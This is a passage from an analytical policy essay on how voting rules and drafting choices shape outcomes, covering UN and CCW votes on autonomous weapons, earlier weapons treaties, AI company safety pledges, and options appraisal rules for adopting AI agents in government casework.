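The 2023 resolution stressed an "urgent need" to address the weapons and asked the Secretary-General to report on states' views. According to the United Nations, the committee held 11 separate votes on parts of the text before approving the whole text. The next resolution set up open consultations in New York, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024). The third, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), sent the subject back to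 Geneva and called on the CCW's members to work towards completing their elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations".

| Year | First Committee (for, against, abstaining) | Full Assembly (for, against, abstaining) | Next step in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | 152, 4, 11 | A report on states' views |
| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | 166, 3, 15 | Consultations in New York |
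| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 | Completion of the elements in the CCW |

Small changes in these totals mean little because attendance varies. In 2023, ten fewer states voted in the full Assembly than in the committee. In October 2026, weeks before the CCW conference, 163 states voted in the committee for a further resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

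The 2024 vote is the clearest example of how the decision rule affects the outcome. The resolution passed although Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. In the CCW, Russia's objection alone would have blocked it.

Majority voting would not necessarily have produced a treaty. None of the three resolutions in the table started negotiations, though no state had a veto. Human Rights Watch attributes the 2024 resolution's failure to do so to vigorous opposition from a few states, notably the United States. Stop Killer Robots complains in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) that the 2025 text did not reflect the majority's wish for urgent negotiations either.

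Supporters probably had the votes for a stronger text. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument by August 2026, two-thirds of the UN's members. The sponsors seem to have preferred a modest text with more than 150 votes to an ambitious one that military powers would have opposed and perhaps ignored.

The same briefing describes how a majority could have acted within the CCW. Under Article 8 of the convention, any state party can propose a new protocol, and if 65 or more parties agree, the UN must convene a negotiating conference. At the time of the briefing, 66 parties had said they were ready to negotiate on the experts' text, although not all had asked for a binding result. But Article 8 also requires such a conference to adopt protocols in the same manner as the convention itself, which governments adopted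 by consensus in 1980, so opponents could claim a veto when the protocol came up for adoption.

States in the CCW decide by consensus partly out of habit. Løvold cites Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, who argues that consensus has changed from "an aspiration to a requirement without which action is impossible". If she is right, states could in principle change the practice, although those that benefit from it would resist.

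The two forums differ in more than their voting rules. An Assembly resolution of this kind is a recommendation, so a government can vote for it and change nothing, whereas a CCW mandate starts work that might end in a treaty. The proposals also differed in substance, and the Assembly has 193 members to the CCW's 128. The comparison gives clear evidence that the decision rule determines whether a few objectors can stop a text, but almost no evidence about framing, because nobody put the same proposal to both bodies.

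A change in the voting rule reversed the outcome for the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons. On 28 March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the finished text at a conference that required consensus. Five days later, the General Assembly, which did not require consensus, adopted the same text by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions.

But a vote could not make the major exporters take part. Russia never signed. The United States signed but did not ratify, and in 2019 it announced that it no longer intended to. China abstained in the vote but joined in 2020, so a power that stays out at first can still join later.

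### Landmines and cluster munitions

Campaigners against landmines met the same obstacle in the CCW and got around it by pursuing a treaty elsewhere. In May 1996, CCW members tightened their rules on anti-personnel mines but did not ban them. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited willing governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a ban. At the final talks in Oslo, a two-thirds vote could settle disputes. The United States asked for changes, including an exception for Korea, but the other governments refused, and 122 states signed the treaty without the United States in December 1997.

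In 2006, the CCW's review conference declined to start negotiations on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, and agreed only to further expert talks. Norway announced a separate process as the conference ended, and 107 states adopted a ban in Dublin in May 2008. The weak mandate did not keep Norway in the CCW, which suggests that the word "elaborate" may not keep treaty supporters there either.

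Scholars who credit the frame usually start with Richard Price's *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998). Price argues that campaigners made mines a humanitarian problem instead of an ordinary military one by comparing them to already stigmatized weapons, such as poison gas, and demanding that governments justify them in public. The dates complicate this account, because about 40 governments already supported a ban in May 1996, when the CCW failed to agree on one. The humanitarian frame had spread before the talks moved, but that support was not enough under the CCW's consensus rule. Still, Axworthy's invitation would have attracted few governments if the campaign had not already persuaded them.

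The cluster munitions talks offer better evidence about drafting. In *The Prohibition of Cluster Munitions* (2009), Brian Rappert and Richard Moyes stress how the treaty's definition was built. The draft covered cluster munitions in general and left space for exceptions, so a government that wanted to keep a weapon had to show that the weapon did not cause unacceptable harm. In the CCW, critics had been expected to show which weapons were unacceptable.

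Britain wanted to keep a shell whose bomblets were designed to destroy themselves if they failed to explode. Evidence from southern Lebanon, where Israel had fired similar bomblets in 2006, showed that many had neither exploded nor destroyed themselves. During the Dublin conference the prime minister, Gordon Brown, gave up the shell. The definition put Britain on the defensive, but Brown also faced the evidence from Lebanon, critical newspapers and allies who wanted a deal. The case therefore does not show what the definition's presumption would have achieved alone.

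Sceptics explain both treaties more simply, arguing that the states that joined had little to lose. Military experts convened by the International Committee of the Red Cross reported in 1996 that anti-personnel mines had limited military value. The countries that relied on them most, or thought they might need them, largely stayed out. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan have joined neither treaty.

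Adam Bower replies in *Norms without the Great Powers* (2017) that a treaty can still influence countries that haven't joined it. The United States, for example, hardly used anti-personnel mines in the two decades after the ban, though this was partly because its wars in those years gave it few reasons to lay minefields. The treaty's effects are easier to see among its members, which have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines.

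The absence of major powers from the landmine and cluster munitions treaties mattered more once one of them went to war. Russia laid mines across large areas of Ukraine after its full-scale invasion in 2022. Both armies fired cluster munitions, and from 2023 the United States supplied some of Ukraine's. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, then left the landmine treaty between December 2025 and February 2026. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions treaty. These countries had been willing to give up the weapons without Russia only as long as an attack seemed unlikely.

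A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated outside the CCW would face this problem sooner, because armies already use such weapons in Ukraine and expect more from them than they did from mines. But staying in the CCW to keep the major powers involved does not guarantee better rules. In 2011 the United States backed a CCW protocol that would have restricted only some cluster munitions. About 50 states, many of them parties to the stronger treaty, objected that the protocol would legitimise the rest, and it failed because the CCW decides by consensus.

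### Did a company's pledge change a release?

Company commitments raise the same dispute, with sales and reputation in place of national security. To show that a pledge mattered, someone has to find a release that a company delayed, or a safeguard it added, only because of the pledge.

Anthropic turned on stricter safeguards in May 2025, after its biology tests were inconclusive. This is a good candidate for a decision that depended on a document's wording, because Anthropic's policy called for the safeguards. Two months later OpenAI added biological safeguards to an agent built into ChatGPT, and it also cited its own framework. The frameworks may have caused both decisions. But both companies also feared the same disaster, and the safeguards did not stop either from selling its product, so a company with no framework might have done the same.

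Pledges have been less reliable at getting companies to publish. Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published its model card, the document that describes a model's tests and limits, weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, while Google said it was keeping them. The pledge had not led Google to publish a report on the day of release, but it gave critics a standard to hold the company to.

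*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on promises they had made from 2023 onwards. The average score was 53 per cent, and the highest was OpenAI's, at 83 per cent. The average for protecting model weights from theft was only 17 per cent. These scores rest on public evidence, since outsiders can usually see only what a company discloses, so a company that kept its excellent security secret would score badly. Even a perfect score would not show that a company acted because of its pledge.

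Thresholds offer a clearer test of whether wording affects outcomes. Suppose a company's policy requires extra safeguards for any model that scores above 50 on a test of dangerous knowledge. Models that score 49 and 51 are almost equally dangerous, so if the company adds safeguards only to the second, it is following the rule. If it adds them gradually as scores rise, its own judgement or fear of scandal would also explain the pattern. In practice, each company releases too few models for a firm conclusion, and it writes both the test and the threshold.

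Anthropic had already dropped its general promise to pause when it paused releases in November 2026, so other reasons were enough to make it pause. If it had paused under the 2023 policy, many people would have credited the policy, perhaps wrongly. But it could also be wrong to conclude that the old policy had no effect, since years of working under it may have made a pause easier to propose.

Internal records could help settle this. The most useful would show the release date planned before the safety tests, the objections staff raised, and whether managers cited the policy or a commercial reason when they changed the date. The outside evaluators Anthropic and OpenAI offered to admit in September 2026 could look for these records, if their access covers launch decisions as well as models.

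## Which drafting and review practices keep options open?

Several governments require officials to describe what would happen if a proposal didn't go ahead. This makes it harder to leave out the option of not proceeding, as the invented ministry paragraph did, but officials can still describe that option so badly that nobody would choose it.

### The option of not proceeding

In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects and their alternatives. From 1978, regulations from the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, explicitly required agencies to include no action among the alternatives. In January 2025, President Trump ordered the council to propose rescinding its regulations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Council on Environmental Quality Rescinds NEPA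 Regulations*. The Council on Environmental Quality (2026) finalized their removal a year later. Agencies must still consider no action because Congress added that requirement to the Act in June 2023.

The wording in the U.S. Code favours the proposal over doing nothing, though. Agencies must analyse "any negative environmental impacts of not implementing" a proposal, but the sentence does not mention any benefits of doing nothing. Alternatives must also "meet the purpose and need of the proposal", and doing nothing rarely does.

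Courts will do little to correct a thin analysis. *NEPA Without CEQ* (2026) explains that in May 2025 the Supreme Court confirmed that the National Environmental Policy Act is "purely procedural". The Court also told judges to give agencies "substantial judicial deference", according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program. An agency that has described the no-action alternative can still reject it. Reviews under the Act can cover data centres that need federal land or permits, and the White House's AI Action Plan proposed exempting more data centres from detailed study.

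The European Commission's impact assessments compare options with a baseline in which EU policy does not change, but the Commission can sometimes skip the assessment. In November 2025 it proposed delaying parts of the AI Act without a full one. In *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026), the Commission promises more assessments with a narrower focus, but keeps exceptions for "extreme urgency". In those cases, it need only publish a "mini" assessment after adopting the proposal, according to The Good Lobby (2026), a campaign group. The board that checks assessments can't question whether the matter was urgent. Claiming that AI is arriving too fast to wait could therefore help the Commission avoid the comparison with unchanged policy that would have tested that claim.

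Even a compulsory baseline leaves the writer a lot of freedom. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA 2017) defines a baseline as the best assessment of the world without the proposed rule. Because that world will change anyway, the writer has to forecast it. The economist Whittington argues that American guidance lets agencies make too many of their own assumptions about matters such as technological innovation. In an AI proposal, the assumption about innovation may decide the result. The "2030 baseline" in the invented paragraph is an example.

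British officials work under stricter instructions. HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)*, the government's manual for comparing options, requires them to include "business as usual" on a shortlist of about five options, even if it fails to meet the proposal's objectives. They must describe it fairly, because exaggerating its costs and risks makes government action look better than it is. They should also usually state each option's full costs, not just the difference from business as usual. The invented paragraph would then have given two totals, £1 billion and £600 million, instead of "an extra £400 million".

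Business as usual can be shortlisted even when it can't be chosen, because under the same guidance an option that misses the objectives can't be value for money. If the objective is to have AI agents process 60 per cent of claims by 2030, keeping the present staff fails before anyone compares costs. It might succeed if the objective is to pay the right benefit within ten days. HM Treasury prefers objectives that describe results, like the second, but allows objectives like the first where a larger programme has already established the need.

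Its example is a railway to a new town. Officials who choose the signalling system need not justify the railway again. This is sensible for signals, but it means that the document that sets up the programme should address whether to use AI agents at all. If a national strategy assumes adoption, officials can follow the rules in every later appraisal without considering whether to use agents.

### Serious alternatives and token ones

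The Regulatory Policy Committee, an independent watchdog, checks the British government's assessments of new regulations. Its *How the quality of regulatory assessments compares across departments* (2026) covers 122 assessments. Only 70 per cent were fit for purpose when departments first submitted them, but 95 per cent passed after revision. The committee's concerns were mainly about the reasons for acting and the choice of options. The Department for Transport did best, though one in seven of its first submissions failed.

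The Regulatory Policy Committee (2026) tells departments that it often sees assessments that haven't properly explored "do nothing" and non-regulatory options. The committee's *Duty to inform workers of right to join a union* examines an assessment that listed three options: doing nothing, the preferred option, and all the other combinations grouped as one. Civil Service World's *Regulation ‘too often the default response’ to policy problems, report warns* reports that people interviewed by the think tank Re:State said officials often write options assessments after a decision to regulate, to justify it. Outsiders may struggle to check this because the UK government's *Template for options assessment* allows departments to remove long-list options before publication.

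The ratings are better evidence of poor analysis than of bad faith. An official who writes one thin paragraph on doing nothing may be short of time. The improvement after revision shows that a reviewer who can reject a document gets a better one, but not that any minister then chose differently. The committee also doesn't see proposals that departments dropped because doing nothing looked better. These assessments concern new rules, so a weak "do nothing" option favours regulation, whereas in a paper on using AI agents it would favour deployment.

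Reviewers probably have more influence if they see a proposal early. The National Audit Office's *Using alternatives to regulation to achieve policy objectives* (2014) advised departments to start early to reduce the risk of settling on one option before exploring others. Britain has since moved the committee's scrutiny to an earlier stage, where it concentrates on the rationale and the options.

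### Remedies, and who has tested them

Asking officials to consider the opposite is the remedy that has been tested most directly on them. *Designing to Debias*, by Nagtegaal, Tummers and colleagues, studied anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees. In the study, 1,221 British public managers and employees saw either a low or a high number, then said how many days staff should have to answer an email and what performance rating an employee deserved. Before answering, some had to give two reasons why the number they had seen was wrong.

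When participants did not have to give two reasons, the average answers of the low-number and high-number groups differed by 20 days in the email task and 18.6 points out of 100 in the rating task. Giving two reasons reduced the gaps to 13.8 days and 9.8 points, which removed about a third of the effect in the first task and nearly half in the second. The exercise may do less in a ministry, because the instructions told participants whether the number was too high or too low. The tasks were also hypothetical, and fewer than a third of the participants were managers.

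The details of the request seem to matter. Nagtegaal and colleagues cite earlier research in which listing two reasons reduced another bias but listing ten did not, perhaps because people who run out of reasons decide that they were right. They also cite an experiment in which politicians who were asked to justify their decisions made less well-informed ones. In another study they cite, *Behavioral Public HR* (Cantarelli, Belle and Belardinelli, 2020), teaching public employees about anchoring did not overcome it. A form that asks officials to justify their recommendation may therefore only collect arguments for it. A better form would ask for two reasons why, for example, the 2030 baseline may be too high.

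The other remedies have weaker support, at least as far as officials are concerned:

- **Two frames.** Opposing frames largely cancelled out in experiments on the public, but there seems to be no test of whether officials who see both wordings become consistent. Showing both is cheap. It doesn't help if they share an assumption, as "what we gain by adopting in 2028" and "what we lose by waiting until 2030" do.
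- **Active choice.** Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009), in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, found that 28 percentage points more new employees joined a pension plan when they had to choose than when they had to opt in. They studied employees' own savings, not official decisions.
- **Varied order.** If three reviewers each see a different option first, no option gets the advantage of first place from all of them. This is sound arithmetic, but it helps only with reading, not with an agenda whose items each end in a binding decision.
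- **Expiry dates.** These change what happens if nobody acts, which a review date does not. The Regulatory Policy Committee (2026) complains that reviews often find a regulation working less well than it should, "and yet nothing changes".

Expiry dates can become a formality too. The US Congress set some surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 to expire at the end of 2005, then extended them repeatedly until they lapsed in March 2020. A safeguard with an expiry date will also lapse unless policymakers renew it. And if a ministry's permission to use AI agents expires after its caseworkers have left, the ministry will have to renew the permission regardless of the evidence.

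### The invented paragraph, rewritten

A more open version of the ministry's paragraph might read:

> (a) Ministers must decide whether any department should use AI agents for routine casework. (b) If suppliers keep improving agents at the present rate, we think there is a 70 per cent chance that the agents will match caseworkers' accuracy on routine claims by the end of 2028. If agents are less accurate than caseworkers in that year's trials, that would count against this forecast. (c) Casework costs £1 billion a year. We expect it to cost the same in 2030 with today's staffing and pay, or £600 million if agents process 60 per cent of claims. (d) No department may let agents decide claims until its head satisfies an independent reviewer that the agents make no more errors than caseworkers. If the evidence is unclear, caseworkers keep the work. Each approval lapses after two years unless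 ministers renew it. (e) Ministers will choose the scale, supplier and safeguards together, as one package costing at most £100 million. (f) Ministers can keep present arrangements, improve conventional software, test agents alongside caseworkers in three departments, or plan a full rollout by 2030. We recommend the test. We rejected hiring more caseworkers because of the cost, and a full rollout by 2028 because departments could not train supervisors in time.

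Sentence (a) now names the decision and the people who will make it, so a minister who doubts that agents are suitable can say so without challenging the paper's premise. The forecast in (b) now covers what agents will be able to do and leaves decisions about their use to ministers, and it passes the four tests for a forecast. Example (c) now gives totals instead of a comparison with a projected baseline.

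The change in (d) reverses the burden of proof as well as making the text clearer. An equally explicit paragraph could say that agents will take over unless a reviewer finds that they make more errors. Caution is preferable here because a wrongly refused benefit can leave someone unable to pay the rent, while delay mostly costs money. Departments also need a way to gather the proof, or the rule would amount to a ban, so agents can work alongside caseworkers during the test while the caseworkers still make the decisions.

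Choosing one package in (e) stops an early decision on scale from using up the money for safeguards. The list in (f) includes the option of not using agents, along with the reasons for leaving out other options. A minister who thinks hiring is worth the cost can ask for the figures.

### The costs of spelling everything out

The new paragraph is nearly twice as long as the old one and still frames the problem, because it treats casework as a matter of cost and accuracy. Claimants who want to talk to a person might describe the problem differently. The recommended test also sits between doing little and doing a lot. *Choice Based on Reasons* (Simonson, 1989) found that consumers often favour the middle option in a range. The British shortlist also typically places the preferred option between a more ambitious version and a less ambitious one.

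Requiring department heads to make an active choice doesn't remove the need for a default. Some will miss the deadline, and the rules must cover their departments too. The best the drafter can do is choose a default whose consequences are tolerable and easy to reverse.

Long lists of options take time to assess. In a road-building example, HM Treasury sets out four possible scopes, four solutions, three kinds of contractor, three timetables and four kinds of funding, which make 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 576 combinations. Dropping the unsuitable choices leaves 36, still far too many to study in detail, and officials must cut them to about five. They judge each category in light of the choices they preferred in earlier ones, so the order of the categories can influence which options survive. Recording the reason for each rejection, as the guidance requires, is more practical than keeping every option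 open. The guidance also tells officials to match their effort to the size and risk of the proposal, so a £20,000 trial of transcription software needs less analysis than a national rollout.

Sometimes clarity would prevent an agreement. In November 1967 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 242, which called for Israel's withdrawal "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". The English text did not specify whether this meant all the territories, so governments that disagreed on that point could still vote for it. The resolution became a basis for later peace talks, including those between Egypt and Israel, although its meaning is still in dispute. Similarly, the 2023 mandate on autonomous weapons left the legal form open, which allowed drafting to begin.

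Deliberate ambiguity is easiest to defend when all the parties know about it and have agreed when to resolve it. It is much harder to defend inside a ministry, where someone has the authority to settle the question. Ministers have not agreed on a plan if half of them think "rollout" means three departments and the others think it means thirty.

A drafter may reasonably accept a presumption when someone with the authority to decide the matter has already done so, or when the reader can't affect it. A health regulator that writes guidance on AI note-taking software may presume that doctors use it, because many do. A small country planning its schools may presume that foreign companies will release more capable models. In both cases, one sentence disclosing the presumption is enough, for example: "We assume that companies will continue to release more capable models, and we will revise this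 plan if governments agree to stop them." A paper for the governments that could reach such an agreement would need to argue for the same presumption.

Disclosing a presumption lets readers challenge it, but may not make them less likely to follow it. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) told people that a form about end-of-life care had a default and let them change their answers. The warning did little to weaken the default's effect. When readers can still decide, a drafter should therefore disclose the presumption and also ask them for an explicit answer.
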